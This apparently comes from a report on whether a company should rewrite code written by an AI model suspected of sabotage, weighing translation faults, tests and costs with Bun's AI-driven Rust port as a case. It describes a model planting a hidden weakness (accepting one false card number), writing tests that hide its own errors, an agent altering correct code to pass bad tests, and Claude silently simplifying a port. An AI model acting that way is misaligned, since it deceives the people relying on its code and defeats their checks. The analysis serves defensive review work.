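Using a second developer's model could give the company useful protection against deliberate sabotage, even if the two models often make the same ordinary mistakes. Two developers are unlikely to have planted the same hidden weakness unless one attacker reached both or one model learned from the other's output.

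### Translating faults and losing behaviour

A translation can copy faults from the original code. Bun's Zig code had an off-by-one error in how it stored file names. The agents copied the error into Rust and left a temporary value in place, which cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects then reached the limit and triggered the old error. A planted weakness could survive the same way. If the suspect model had made the payment code accept one particular false card number, a faithful translation would preserve that rule, because it is meant to keep the program's behaviour.

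Bad habits in the original code also carry over to the rewrite. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, criticises the original code more than the translation. Piirainen quotes his complaint about "abuse of assertions".

A translation can also be unfaithful to the original. The programmer vjeux asked Claude to port a Pokémon game to Rust line by line, and Claude quickly produced thousands of lines that compiled. He later found that it had "simplified" anything complicated. It had also described a Pokémon's move in two incompatible ways in two files, so the parts didn't work together.

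Rewriting from a specification avoids copying the old faults but loses whatever nobody wrote down, like the shop's rounding rule or the security fixes missing from vinext. If the company has no specification it trusts, someone has to read the suspect code and decide which of its behaviours the business wants.

Tests written by the distrusted model can't settle this. Suppose company policy is a 5% discount, but the model gave 10% and wrote this test:

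`assert discount(200) == 180`

A correct replacement returns 190 and fails the test. An agent told to make every test pass would then change the correct answer to the wrong one. If the model had hidden a weakness on purpose, it would also have had no reason to write a test that exposed it.

Tests that other people wrote are better evidence. Bun 1.4 runs tests that the developers of Node.js, a competing program, wrote for their own product. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) describes a stricter check on a later port, of a tool that finds errors in TypeScript code. The port passed all 51,210 checks in TypeScript's official test suite, but Sumner didn't think this was enough, so his team deliberately misconfigured 72 open-source projects and compared the errors that the original and the port reported. This method relies on the original being trustworthy. Otherwise, people have to judge every difference,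 and the comparison can't reveal faults that both versions share.

### The estimate for 3 million lines

At Bun's price of 31 cents a line, generating 3 million lines would cost about $920,000. At the rate implied by Sumner's estimate of three engineers for a year, rewriting 3 million lines by hand would take about 17 person-years and cost $2.9 million at $100 an hour. That is probably too low, because it assumes each engineer translates about 105 lines an hour, twice the careful reading rate in the audit estimate. If the manual rewrite overran as badly as Gergely's example, it would cost about $7.6 million.

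People would also have to write down what the old code should do. If they can do this at the ordinary reading rate of 200 lines an hour, it would take 15,000 hours. Checking the new code would take another 15,000 hours at that rate, or 60,000 at the careful rate.

Bun's port offers a rough way to estimate the work of migration, which here means fixing what breaks, running both versions together, and moving data and users across. Five people signed the announcement of Bun 1.4. If they had spent all 14 weeks between merge and release getting the port ready, they would have worked about 2,300 hours, which scales to about 13,000 hours for 3 million lines. That could be too high because they spent part of the time on new features, or too low because they had no customer records to convert. The higher estimate below doubles the figure.

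| Work | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI generates the code | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| People write down what it should do | $1.5 million | $1.5 million |
| People check the new code | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| Migration | $1.3 million | $2.6 million |
| Total | $5.2 million | $11 million |

Human reading and checking make up more than half of both totals. Even if the AI were free, the lower total would still be $4.3 million. Having a second model write everything again for comparison would cost less than having people read the new code once, so it may be worth the money if it lets people concentrate on the differences.

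Customers would also have work to do. エンジニアノート's *【JS・フロントエンド】Bun 1.3→1.4 移行ログ* (2026) describes four things that stopped working after one Bun user moved two small tools to version 1.4. All four were easy to fix, and the port may not have caused them, but a company with thousands of customers would have to help many of those customers through similar changes.

The audit is cheaper than the rewrite if reviewers read code at the same rate for both. But a company that strongly suspects sabotage might have to read the old code carefully, which would cost $6 million, while it could give a trusted author's new code an ordinary review. The rewrite would then cost about $5.2 million, slightly less than the audit. It would also remove planted code that auditors might have missed, unless someone copied it into the new specification.

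### Rewriting only the critical part

The company will usually do better to rewrite only part of the code. At the same rates, rewriting the 300,000 security-critical lines would cost about $90,000 for generation, $150,000 for the specification, $600,000 for careful checking and $130,000 for migration. The total is about $1 million, compared with $600,000 for a careful audit of the same lines.

The extra $400,000 buys protection against sabotage that an audit would miss. The audit estimate assumed that a planted fault would cost $50 million, that it had an 80% chance of being in the critical code, and that human readers would miss it there half the time. On the same assumptions, if the rewrite reliably removed the fault, the extra money would be worth spending whenever the chance of sabotage was above 2%.

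Bugs introduced by the rewrite raise that threshold. At the rate of Bun's known regressions, rewriting 300,000 lines would introduce about 11. If each cost $50,000 in repairs and wrong charges, rewriting would be the better choice only if the chance of sabotage were above about 5%. A company that is just changing suppliers should therefore keep its existing code, but one with evidence that someone tampered with the model should seriously consider replacing the critical part.

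The best code to rewrite first is code that does a narrow, standard job, such as checking a password or reading a common file format, because outside tests often exist for it. Pricing rules recorded only in the code are a poor choice, even if a lot of money depends on them. The company would do better to audit those rules line by line with the people who set the prices.
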